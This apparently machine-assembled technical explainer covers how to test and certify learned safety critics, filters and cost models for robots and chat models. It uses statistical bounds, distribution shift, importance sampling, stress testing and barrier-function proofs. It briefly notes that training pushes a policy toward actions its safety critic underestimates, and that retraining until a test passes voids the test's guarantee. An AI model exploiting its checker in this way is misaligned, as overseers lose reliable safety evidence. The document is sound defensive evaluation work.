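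A reviewer can check how accurate the critic is in ordinary use by testing it on states that the released policy visits. The reviewer runs the policy from realistic starting positions and samples states along the way, so common situations appear often. The FOCAL check used visited states. However, a good policy spends most of its time in safe places, so even a large sample may contain few failures.

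Testing states near the estimated boundary shows how many of a filter's decisions are likely to be wrong. A filter acts only on whether the estimate crosses the cut-off, so a small error matters near the cut-off but may be harmless elsewhere. In FOCAL, the cut-off is zero, and an estimate of −1 means that no violation is within reach. States near the cut-off can be common. The hazard estimate was −0.1 or higher in 22 percent of the states that FOCAL's policy visited on DroneRun, and in 39 percent on a running task called Hopper. However, testing only near the boundary will miss a critic's confident mistakes, such as an estimate of −1 for a deadly state.

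A reviewer can use a second estimator to find likely errors before running any rollouts. If two critics estimate the same quantity and one outputs 1 percent where the other outputs 30 percent, at least one of them is wrong. FOCAL allows this check within a single system because it estimates the hazard of each state and, separately, of each action in that state. If a state is infeasible, every action there must be infeasible too. Keswani and colleagues found that fewer than 5 percent of the transitions in each training batch on AntVelocity broke this rule, and they excluded those transitions from the policy's training. Reviewers can find mistakes efficiently by checking states where the estimates disagree, but the error rate in those states doesn't measure the overall error rate. Comparing estimates also can't reveal an error that both estimators share.

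The reviewer has to use knowledge of the task to choose rare states. For the warehouse vehicle, these might include a sharp turn with a full load, a wet floor or a person kneeling behind a pallet. They test whether the critic estimates a high risk for dangers that were rare or absent in training. A high false-safe rate on these states could matter more than a good average, depending on how severe the accidents would be.

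A reviewer who mixes these groups has to weight the results by how often each group is visited before quoting an overall error rate. For example, suppose boundary states make up 10 percent of visits, and the critic misjudges 30 percent of them and 2 percent of the rest. Its error rate in ordinary use is then 4.8 percent. If the reviewer took half the test sample from the boundary and didn't correct for it, the measured rate would be 16 percent.

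### Comparison with a reference critic

In a small enough problem, a reviewer can compare a neural critic with a table that stores a separate estimate for every state. Unlike the table, the network can fail to distinguish neighbouring states, so a large difference between their estimates suggests an error in the network.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, trained both kinds of critic for driving in a simulated city. The driver chooses among "options", each a series of moves towards the next intersection in one direction. The critic estimates the probability that the whole series will be safe. The table has two entries for each position and option, one for school hours, when there are pedestrians near the school, and one for other times. The smaller of the two maps has 23 by 23 cells and four options, so its table has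 4,232 entries.

The paper calls the learned estimates accurate, but supports this with heat maps and reports no error figure. The maps, on which dark cells are certainly unsafe and yellow cells certainly safe, show that the neural critic recognises the street with the pedestrians. They would not show whether the critic understates small risks tenfold, because risks of 0.1 and 1 percent would have almost the same colour. The paper also compares rewards and violations when each critic guides training, but this again tests the policy more than the critic.

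The table is also an estimate, learned from sampled moves with the same kind of update as the network, and every entry starts at 0.5. A reviewer who knows the simulator's transition probabilities could calculate a better reference using a rule in the paper. The rule is that an option's safety equals the safety of its next move multiplied by the safety of whatever remains, averaged over the possible outcomes. Ascari and colleagues prove that if every option ends within N moves, applying this rule N times to any starting table gives the exact values. The reviewer could then report the average and largest errors over all entries.

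The reference also needs the inputs that affect risk. On the smaller map the driver has inertia, so with probability 0.3 it repeats its previous move regardless of what it chooses. The risk of turning left beside the pedestrians depends on which way the driver was going, but neither critic receives the previous move. Both could give the same estimate, and it could be too low for a driver moving towards the pedestrians. Including the previous move, which has five possible values, would bring the exact table to 21,160 entries, which a computer can still handle easily.

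### When conditions change

A critic's measured accuracy applies to the conditions of the test. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, measured how much it changes with a robot arm that plugs a USB connector into a slot. Their critic outputs a risk and a measure of how little evidence supports it, and raises an alarm if either is too high. They set both cut-offs before the robot began learning, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs, and then left them unchanged. For the shifted conditions, they added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. They compared their critic with an ensemble and with an ordinary critic based on the one by Srinivasan and colleagues:

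| | Unsafe runs missed, familiar | Unsafe runs missed, shifted | False alarms, familiar | False alarms, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVI | 18% | 43% | 14% | 9% |
| Ensemble | 18% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| Ordinary critic | 42% | 49% | 19% | 35% |

SEVI and the ensemble had fewer false alarms under the shift but missed far more unsafe runs. A reviewer who looked only at false alarms would conclude that both had improved. The share of unsafe runs that SEVI missed also rose in both simulated tasks, from 8 to 27 percent in removing a block from a stack and from 34 to 52 percent in moving a nut onto a peg.

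Under shifted conditions, SEVI's ECE on the USB task rose only from 0.07 to 0.09, and its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.94, yet the critic missed 43 percent of unsafe runs. These results are compatible because Shithil and Liu report ECE and AUROC as measures of the critic's uncertainty estimates, not of its success at detecting unsafe runs. A developer who quoted only the ECE of 0.09 would leave readers unaware of the missed runs.

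The filter was still useful. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events over three hours of learning on the real robot, compared with 35 for the ordinary critic with the same recovery policy. These counts show the benefit of the whole system and don't change the filter's miss rate.

When Ju and colleagues tested their simulated walking robot on uneven ground and with stronger pushes than in training, the estimates from its ensemble of critics differed more in unfamiliar situations. A reviewer can use these differences to find states worth testing. Those states also need testing because the shield's formula allows a larger departure from the safety condition when the critics' estimates differ, so the shield corrects a dangerous action less.

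Some shifts do much less damage than others. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) sets a calibrated limit on the risk that a robot policy may take before it declines to act. The limit held when the researchers calibrated on five objects and tested on five others, and when they moved to a different set of tasks. It failed when they raised a noise setting above 0.20, the top of the calibrated range. The median violation rate was 4.4 percent at 0.20, 8.7 percent at 0.25 and 11.2 percent at 0.30. Because the rate rose gradually, a reviewer can test several levels beyond the calibrated range to find how far conditions may drift before the risk becomes unacceptable.

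## How much can a limited number of tests prove?

Suppose a warehouse robot completes 500 test episodes without hitting anyone. Its true risk may be zero, but a robot that hits someone in one of every 200 episodes on average would have an 8 percent chance of the same result. A clean record therefore supports only an upper bound on the risk, and that bound falls as the number of clean tests grows.

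### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the probability that an episode ends in failure. If the episodes are independent, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, a reviewer finds the p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Supporting a risk below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 failure-free episodes. If the true risk were higher, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5 percent of the time. If one episode fails, the reviewer adds the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none and solves again for the number of episodes, which gives about 4,740. With two failures, it takes about 6,300.

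The Clopper-Pearson interval generalizes this calculation to any number of failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses it to bound the probability that a language model answers a given prompt harmfully. The paper's interval is two-sided, so it splits the 5 percent error probability between the lower and upper ends, which raises the zero-failure upper bound from about 3/n to about 3.7/n. After 3,000 episodes without a failure, the one-sided bound is 0.10 percent and the two-sided bound is 0.12 percent, so a report should state which one it uses.

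Small samples prove very little. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a harmful output with a probability of one in a million will go unseen if testers generate only ten answers per prompt. Ten safe answers support an upper bound of 26 percent on the probability of a harmful output for that prompt.

The formula also requires independent episodes drawn from the conditions in which the robot will work. If a deterministic simulator runs each of 30 warehouse layouts 100 times, the repeats add no information. The 3,000 episodes then count as 30, and the bound is 9.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

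### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Supporting a claim that the risk is below one in a million takes about 3 million episodes without a failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates the testing time needed for software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors, where the permitted failure probability can be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. One copy would have to run for more than a million years before testers could expect a failure, and 10,000 copies running at the same time would need 114 years.

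Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. In one, the failure probability per input dropped from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six measurements. They extended that trend and found that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs. They calculated that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend continues far below any failure rate anyone has measured.

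Another approach is to combine several imperfect parts. If three programs each fail once in a million executions and a majority vote decides the output, the vote fails about three times in a trillion, provided the programs fail independently. At one execution per second, that is about a one in 100 million chance of failure per hour. Without assuming independence, the chance could be from zero to about 1 percent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

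Testers can't confirm independence quickly either. Suppose two programs fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures, but that wouldn't prove that joint failures are as rare as independence implies.

The same problem arises when a safety layer checks a robot's actions. Training pushes the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates, so if the layer relies on the same critic, it may miss most of the dangerous actions that the policy proposes. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action in one episode in 1,000, and the layer misses one in 1,000 dangerous actions in general. Multiplying these rates gives one accident in a million episodes, but the risk could be close to one in 1,000.

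Simulators can shorten testing by running faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that this could work for a slow system. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years. But the resulting bound applies to the simulator, and more simulated episodes won't reveal a danger that the simulator leaves out. For risks too small to measure, a developer needs another kind of evidence, such as a proof that covers all states.

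### A label audit

For a chat assistant, each test needs a person to judge a reply, so labels are usually scarcer than simulated episodes. Suppose a cost model accepts 9,800 of 10,000 replies. People check a random 500 of the accepted replies and find 5 harmful. The estimated harmful share is 1 percent, or 98 of the 9,800.

To find the upper bound, the reviewer looks for the harmful share p at which a sample of 500 would contain five or fewer harmful replies only 5 percent of the time:

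$$\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{500}{i}p^i(1-p)^{500-i}=0.05$$

The solution is about 2.1 percent, so the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is about 205 harmful replies, more than twice the estimate. If people checked 2,000 replies and found 20 harmful, the estimate would still be 98, but the upper bound would fall to about 140. Even if they checked 500 and found none harmful, the upper bound would be 59.

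These bounds account for sampling error but not labelling mistakes. If labellers recognise only four in five harmful replies, the bound of 205 rises to about 256. The sample also has to be random. If the developer picks 500 replies to common questions, the calculation doesn't cover replies to unusual questions.

This audit also cannot measure the false-safe rate, which depends partly on how many of the 200 rejected replies were harmful. To estimate it, the reviewer needs a second sample from those replies.

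### Combining many scores with few labels

The audit ignores everything that a model could say about the 9,300 accepted replies that nobody checked. Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses such predictions without assuming that they are right. To estimate an average, such as the harmful share, it calculates

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i)-Y_i\bigr)$$

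The first term is the average model score f over N unlabelled replies. The second is the model's average error on n labelled replies, where Y is the human label, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe. Subtracting it corrects the model's tendency to overestimate or underestimate harm.

Suppose an assistant without a filter writes 10,000 replies, and people label 500 of them. A judge model flags 22 percent of the other 9,500 as harmful. On the labelled replies, it flags 21 percent while people find 18 percent harmful, so the judge overstates harm by 3 points. The corrected estimate is 22 − 3 = 19 percent.

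The 95 percent interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances measure how much the model's errors and its scores vary. If the judge and the people disagree on 25 of the 500 labelled replies, the interval is ±2.1 points. With labels alone it would be ±3.4 points, and narrowing it to 2.1 would take about 1,270 labels instead of 500.

*PPI++* (2023) notes that inaccurate predictions from the judge model can make the original method's interval wider than the one from labels alone. It adds a weight λ that reduces the model's influence, and at λ = 0 the formula uses only the labels. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even when the model is biased.

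The method helps least with rare harms that a filter has already missed. In the label audit, the cost model accepted all 9,800 replies, so its verdicts add nothing to the human labels. Its detailed scores, or a second judge, could add something. But with five harmful replies among 500, the judge can make at most five errors on harmful replies, and the interval formula uses an approximation that needs a large sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues give versions that avoid this approximation.

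In every case, the labelled and unlabelled replies must come from the same distribution, unless the analysis corrects for a known difference. The judge must also be independent of the labelled data. If the developer trains the judge on the 500 labels and then uses the same labels to measure its error, the correction will usually be too small.

A cost critic can be used in the same way for a robot. The reviewer could average its estimates over 100,000 real starting positions, then correct that average using rollouts from 500 of them. This works when the critic predicts the quantity that the rollouts measure. The standard formula assumes real inputs that lack labels, so it does not apply if a learned model generates the trajectories as well as their outcomes. *PERRY* (2025) argues that this case needs a different method.

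### HC-RLHF and the safety test

HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, makes a statistical test part of training. It follows the Seldonian framework, a class of algorithms that must limit the probability of returning a model that breaks a stated constraint. Such an algorithm may also return "No Solution Found". The procedure is:

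1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Train a candidate on the first set under a pessimistic limit. The average cost score plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below the limit.
3. Let the candidate answer the prompts in the safety set, and score the answers with the cost model. Release the candidate only if an upper confidence bound on the average score is at or below zero.

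The pessimism in the second step makes the candidate more likely to pass. Training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts and favours those that look safe, some of which look safe by luck. The third step supplies the guarantee, using the bound

$$U=\bar C+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

Here C̄ is the average cost score on m held-out prompts, s is the standard deviation of those scores, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose m is 4,000, the average is −0.2 and s is 5. At the paper's confidence level of 90 percent, t is about 1.28, so U is about −0.1 and the candidate passes. If the scores follow a bell curve, 48 percent of its answers still score above zero, on the harmful side.

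The algorithm can release a model whose true average exceeds the limit only if U is below that average, which happens at most 10 percent of the time with a valid 90 percent bound. The t-based bound assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for thousands of answers unless a few extreme scores dominate. The paper also offers a looser bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known range for the scores. For scores between −20 and 20, its margin would be about 0.68 instead of 0.10.

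The theorem covers only the learned cost model's average score on prompts from the same distribution as the test prompts, not actual harm, individual answers or new kinds of prompt. According to the paper, changing the prompts can weaken the guarantee.

HC-RLHF also trains its cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses in Safe RLHF. A reviewer would therefore need human labels to find out what an average score below zero means.

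The theorem guarantees that each run of the whole procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of releasing an unsafe model. This does not mean that a released model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Suppose a developer runs the procedure 100 times and every candidate is slightly over the safety limit. About ten might pass, which is consistent with the guarantee, but all ten released models would be unsafe.

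The main test of the guarantee consisted of 30 runs of HC-RLHF with Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with each result checked on a large held-out dataset. The paper reports no failures, and the guarantee permits a failure rate of 10 percent. By the zero-failure formula, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after 30 trials without a failure is about 9.5 percent, so the experiment barely supports the claim. Two fewer trials would have put the bound above 10 percent. The trials also drew their training data by resampling, so they may not be fully independent.

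All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all 30 were safe by the cost model's scores, so the experiment provides no evidence about how well the test catches an unsafe candidate.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. This suggests that the pessimistic limit helps, but each method was trained only once per limit, which isn't enough to establish a failure rate. A less circular comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the judge on 100 prompts. For the Llama model, it rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 15.

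### Sampling a learned safe set

Some developers claim that a robot is safe when it starts from any state in a given set. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) tests such claims by sampling. A neural network gives each state a value. Positive values mean safe, which is the reverse of the convention for hazard critics. The claimed safe set contains every state whose value exceeds a threshold.

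The reviewer draws N random states from the set, runs the learned safety policy from each one in a simulator, and counts the k states that lead to a violation. The reviewer then chooses ε and β so that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\beta$$

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the set is unsafe. The calculation is the same as in the label audit, but uses states instead of replies and rollouts instead of human judgements.

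Lin and Bansal derive the result in two ways. Scenario optimisation finds a solution that works for a random sample of cases and bounds how often that solution will fail on new cases. Conformal prediction uses errors on a calibration sample to set a limit on errors in new cases. Both methods give the same inequality, and Lin and Bansal prove that the common "split" form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario problem in general. Reporting both therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

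Their main example involves three simulated cars that must not collide. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a violation, or about 0.020 percent. At 90 percent confidence, the upper bound on the true violation rate is about 0.021 percent. An earlier method by the same researchers required a sample with no violations, which forced them to shrink the guaranteed set. Allowing some violations enlarged that set by about 45 percent but lowered the guaranteed share of safe states in it from 99.999 to 99.974 percent.

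That comparison uses β = 10⁻¹⁶, so the chance of an unrepresentative sample is negligible. With no violations in N samples, going from 95 percent confidence to this level raises the bound from about 3/N to 37/N. Keeping the same bound therefore takes only about 12 times as many samples, which is practical when each simulation takes little compute.

The method assumes that the states are independent draws from a chosen distribution and that the simulator is correct. Lin and Bansal leave guarantees under worst-case disturbances to future work. The choice of distribution matters most for interpreting ε, which is a share of the sampled set, not the risk of an average run. If the unsafe 0.02 percent of states lie in a narrow gap between two cars, and the traffic passes through it in 5 percent of runs, the risk per run could be close to 5 percent.

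A reviewer can correct for this if there is a known limit on how much more often the robot starts in any region than the sample does. If that limit is 100 times, the unsafe share of the robot's starts is at most 100ε, or about 2 percent here. Sampling starting states from real operation makes the correction unnecessary, but the bound then holds only while operation stays the same.

### Searching for rare failures

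When failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling, testers can make them more common and correct for the change. This is called importance sampling. Testers draw runs from an altered distribution q instead of the real distribution p, and weight each run by the ratio of its two probabilities:

$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forklift cuts across the robot's path in one run out of 10,000, and the robot then hits it 20 percent of the time. The tester changes the simulator so that the forklift does this in one run out of 10, which gives each such run a weight of 0.001. In 1,000 runs there will be about 20 collisions, and the estimate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, or 0.002 percent. Ordinary sampling would need 50,000 runs on average to produce one collision.

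The altered distribution must be able to produce every failure that the real one can. If the altered simulator never has a wet floor, the estimate leaves out collisions caused by wet floors. Making wet floors very unlikely is nearly as bad, because a test of 1,000 runs will usually contain none, and the calculated error margin won't reflect the omission. The tester also has to know the real probabilities. If forklifts cut across the robot's path ten times as often as assumed, the estimate is ten times too low.

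In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to chat models. They alter a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. They mix some of the original model into the unsafe version so that every answer the original could give remains possible. On harmful requests, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

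Ordinary sampling shows why such methods are useful. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, 1.6 percent of its answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests. But another model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare errors add up over 10,000 answers. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if every answer were safe. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is weak evidence about another.

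Testers can also divide a rare event into less rare stages, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does with rising score levels. A robot might come within 5 metres of a person in one run out of 100, within 1 metre in one out of 100 of those, and make contact in one out of 100 of those. The probability of contact is then one in a million, but testers can estimate each factor from a few thousand runs. This method requires restarting runs from the intermediate stages, and it works badly if some accidents skip those stages, such as when a shelf collapses without warning.

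Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to fail instead of estimating the total risk. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, trains a second reinforcement learning system to choose the disturbances in a simulator, such as another aircraft's movements. Its goal is to find the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes this as

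$$\max\;P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\in E$$

where s stands for states, a for disturbances and E for the set of failures. The simulator has to be resettable and must report the probability of each step and whether a failure has occurred. The search doesn't need to know how the tested system works inside. Lee used it to find likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system. He also describes a version that finds failures in one system that don't occur in another, which could show what a retrained policy has made worse.

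*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find accidents that no driver could have avoided, and keeps finding the same kinds. Adding knowledge of driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. Even so, the probability of the most likely path to an accident isn't the total probability of an accident, because many other paths may be almost as likely. A search that finds no accidents may also have missed them.

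A search can prove danger more easily than safety. Nazeri and colleagues use one to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. Language models give an exact probability for every word fragment they generate, so the researchers steer the generation towards harmful answers and add up the original model's probabilities for the ones they find. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, however badly the search performs, provided the harm classifier is right about those answers. But a total near zero could mean either that the model is safe or that the search missed most of the harmful answers.

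### Testing again after a failure

The upper bounds above all assume that the developer chose the policy without using the test results. Suppose a robot collides in 4 of 3,000 test layouts. The developer retrains it until it passes those four, then runs the same 3,000 layouts again and finds no collisions. The zero-failure formula gives a bound of 0.1 percent. But if retraining fixed only those four layouts, the robot still collides in about 0.13 percent of new ones. Because the developer kept training until the robot passed, the second test would have found no collisions whatever the true risk.

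The same applies to HC-RLHF, whose proof requires a safety set that had no influence on the candidate. If a candidate fails and the developer adjusts the training based on its scores on that set, the next candidate depends on the set, and the 10 percent limit no longer holds. The pessimistic limit in HC-RLHF's second step doesn't solve this, because it accounts for repeated comparisons on the training set, not the safety set.

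Failed test cases are still useful for training, but the developer then needs new ones for the next test. Even with new cases, repeated attempts raise the chance of passing by luck. A policy with a risk of 0.1 percent per episode has a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 3,000 episodes. If the developer submits ten such policies, each tested on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent.

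Extending a test after seeing the result causes a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose a reviewer plans 3,000 episodes, sees one failure, and continues to 4,740 hoping to see no more. A policy with a 0.1 percent risk of failure per episode can then pass with either no failures in 3,000 episodes or one in 4,740, so its total chance of passing is about 7.6 percent instead of 5 percent.

The remedy is to set the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted error among them. If ten attempts share an overall error limit of 5 percent, each test may wrongly pass a policy only 0.5 percent of the time, which requires about 5,300 clean episodes instead of 3,000. A reviewer who keeps the test cases secret and reports only "pass" or "fail" can use the same 5,300 cases for all ten attempts, because until a policy passes, the developer learns only that the earlier ones failed and gets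 no clue about which cases to train for. Once the developer sees a failed case or a detailed score, the next test needs new cases.

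## What can a mathematical proof certify?

Tests that find no violations can lower the upper bound on a system's risk but never bring it to zero. A proof can, because it shows that no state in a given region violates a given condition, including states that nobody would think to test.

A region contains infinitely many states, but a computer can check them all by bounding a formula over a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose a safety condition holds exactly when 0.21 − 0.1v is at least zero, where v is a robot's speed. For speeds between 0 and 1, the expression is at least 0.11, so one calculation proves the condition for that whole range. For speeds between 2 and 3, it can be as low as −0.09, so the program splits the range and tries again. It stops when it has proved the condition for every piece or found a counterexample, which is a speed at which the condition fails, such as 2.5. SMT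 (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are among the programs that search for counterexamples to formulas like this or prove that none exist.

### The barrier conditions

Developers usually want to prove that a robot can stay safe forever. Checking every possible future is impractical, so they prove two conditions about a single step instead. The conditions use a function h that is zero or positive in the states claimed to be safe:

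$$h(x)<0\quad\text{for every unsafe state }x$$

$$\max_u\,h(f(x,u))\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x)\quad\text{whenever }h(x)\ge0$$

Here f(x, u) is the state that follows x after action u, and α is a number above 0 and at most 1. The first condition places every unsafe state outside the claimed safe set. The second ensures that from any state in the set, some action keeps the robot inside it, because (1 − α)h(x) is never negative there. The same holds at every later state, so the robot can stay safe forever. A smaller α sets a tighter limit on how fast the safety margin h may shrink.

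A function that meets both conditions is a control barrier function. Positive values mean safe, which is the opposite of a hazard critic's sign convention. The conditions guarantee that a safe action exists, but the trained policy may not take it. To prove that the policy is safe, a developer has to replace the maximum with the policy's action or add a filter that enforces the condition.

### A counterexample in a braking problem

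Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance x from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second. It chooses an action every 0.1 seconds and can brake at up to 2 m/s². A state is unsafe if x is below zero.

A learned critic claims that the robot is safe whenever x ≥ v, so h = x − v. The first condition holds, because h is negative whenever x is. For the second, the checker only needs to consider full braking, the best action here. In one step, full braking changes h by

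$$0.21-0.1v$$

This is negative at speeds above 2.1, so a robot on the edge of the claimed safe set leaves it. The checker might return the counterexample x = 6, v = 6. After one step of full braking, x is 5.41 and v is 5.8, which is outside the set. The robot needs 9 metres to stop from a speed of 6, so it will hit the wall. Tests at speeds of up to 2 would not have revealed the problem.

The developer adds the counterexample and similar states to the training data, retrains the critic and runs the checker again. Three possible versions of the critic give these results:

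| Claimed safe set | Second condition | Distance required at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ v | fails above 2.1 m/s | 6 m |
| x ≥ 3v | holds up to 6.1 m/s | 18 m |
| x ≥ v²/4 | holds at every speed | 9 m |

If the robot never exceeds 6 m/s, the second version is a valid proof of safety, but it excludes many states from which the robot could stop. The third version includes every state from which the robot can stop.

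A counterexample to the condition can be a safe state. The first version also fails at x = 3, v = 3, although the robot needs only 2.25 metres to stop from there. The one-step argument doesn't work because the claimed set has the wrong shape.

### From value functions to barriers

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a barrier function. They give a reward of 1 for every safe step and 0 for a step into an unsafe state, which also ends the run. With a discount factor γ, the best possible policy then has the value

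$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \text{from a safe state,}\qquad \frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\ \text{if failure is unavoidable within }k\text{ steps}$$

If γ is 0.99, every state from which the robot can stay safe forever has a value of 100. If an unavoidable failure always happens within 10 steps, every other state has a value of at most 9.6. Subtracting any threshold R between 9.6 and 100 from the value therefore gives a function that meets both barrier conditions.

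The theorem assumes that the system is deterministic and that an unavoidable failure happens within H steps. A second theorem covers a learned value function, provided its error is below γᴴ/(2(1 − γ)) at every state. With γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this allows an error of about 45 (the paper's own example gives 47, which doesn't match the formula). Tan and colleagues call the bound very permissive, but that depends on H. If a failure can become unavoidable 300 steps before it happens, the permitted error falls to about 2.5, and at 500 steps it falls to about 0.3. A heavy vehicle on ice or a slow leak in a hydraulic brake could easily take that long to fail.

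Permitting a large error also weakens the barrier. An error of 45 requires α close to 1, which lets almost the entire margin vanish in one step. With the experiments' threshold of R = 50 and α = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of only about 2.6.

Because the true value function is unknown, Tan and colleagues evaluate the learned barrier with two measures on sampled states. Validity is the share of states at which both barrier conditions hold, and coverage is the share that the function classifies as safe. They trained several networks on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. A plain network averaged 493 points out of a possible 500, but its validity was only 48 percent, so a high score on the task does not show that a network works as a barrier.

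Limiting the network's output to the range of possible values raised validity to 75 percent. Adding direct training on unsafe states raised it to about 100 percent. Ordinary training never visits most unsafe states because runs end at the first violation, so the network's values there can be almost anything.

Validity can look better than it should because the function can violate the conditions only at states it classifies as safe. A function that classifies no states as safe has a validity of 100 percent. The plain network's coverage was 77 percent, and it violated a condition at 52 percent of all states. If both figures describe the same sample, the network violated a condition at about two thirds of the states it classified as safe.

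Even validity near 100 percent isn't a proof. When Tan and colleagues used their best barrier to filter random actions on CartPole, some runs ended in a violation. They attribute these violations to checking validity only at sampled states.

### From a residual to a safe set

Tan and colleagues' second theorem requires a bound on the value error at every state, and a solver can provide one even when the true value is unknown. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different value function. The cost is negative inside a chosen target region and zero elsewhere. The true value W of a state is the lowest discounted total cost that any sequence of actions can achieve, so W is negative if the system can reach the target from that state and zero if it can't. Discounting brings W closer to zero but never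 changes its sign, whereas it can change the sign of the hazard critic targets described earlier.

The true value satisfies an equation that the learned value Ŵ satisfies only approximately. The discrepancy is called the residual, and a solver can bound it because it depends only on the learned network and the system's dynamics. In discrete time, the equation states that W doesn't change under a Bellman update, which chooses the best action, adds the cost of one step and discounts the value of the next state. Let ς be the largest change that this update makes to Ŵ at any state, and let e be the largest difference between Ŵ and W. The update shrinks differences between value functions by at least the factor γ, so

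$$e\le\varsigma+\gamma e\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e\le\frac{\varsigma}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, a residual of at most 0.001 guarantees a value error of at most 0.1. The residual bound has to hold at every state that an update can reach. A small average residual on training data isn't enough, because one large residual could affect the values of many earlier states.

The second route uses the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a differential equation in continuous time. Adding a constant ε to the value changes the residual by exactly λε, where λ is the discount rate. Dividing a bound on the residual by λ therefore gives a bound on the value error, as long as the error at the start of the time period is no larger than that bound.

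A value error of at most ε leaves a band of uncertainty around the boundary of the true set:

$$\{\hat W<-\varepsilon\}\ \subseteq\ \{W<0\}\ \subseteq\ \{\hat W\le\varepsilon\}$$

If Ŵ is below −ε, W must be negative, so the system can reach the target. If Ŵ is between −ε and ε, the proof doesn't show whether the system can reach it.

Solanki and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator, an object that moves along a line and can accelerate at up to 1 unit in either direction. Its state consists of its position and velocity, each between −2.5 and 2.5. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, converted it into an exact formula, and used dReal, an SMT solver, to search for a state with a residual above 0.1. The solver proved that no such state exists, up to a numerical tolerance of 10⁻⁸. Because λ is 1, the bound on the value error is also 0.1. A separate numerical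 solution differed from the network by about 0.01.

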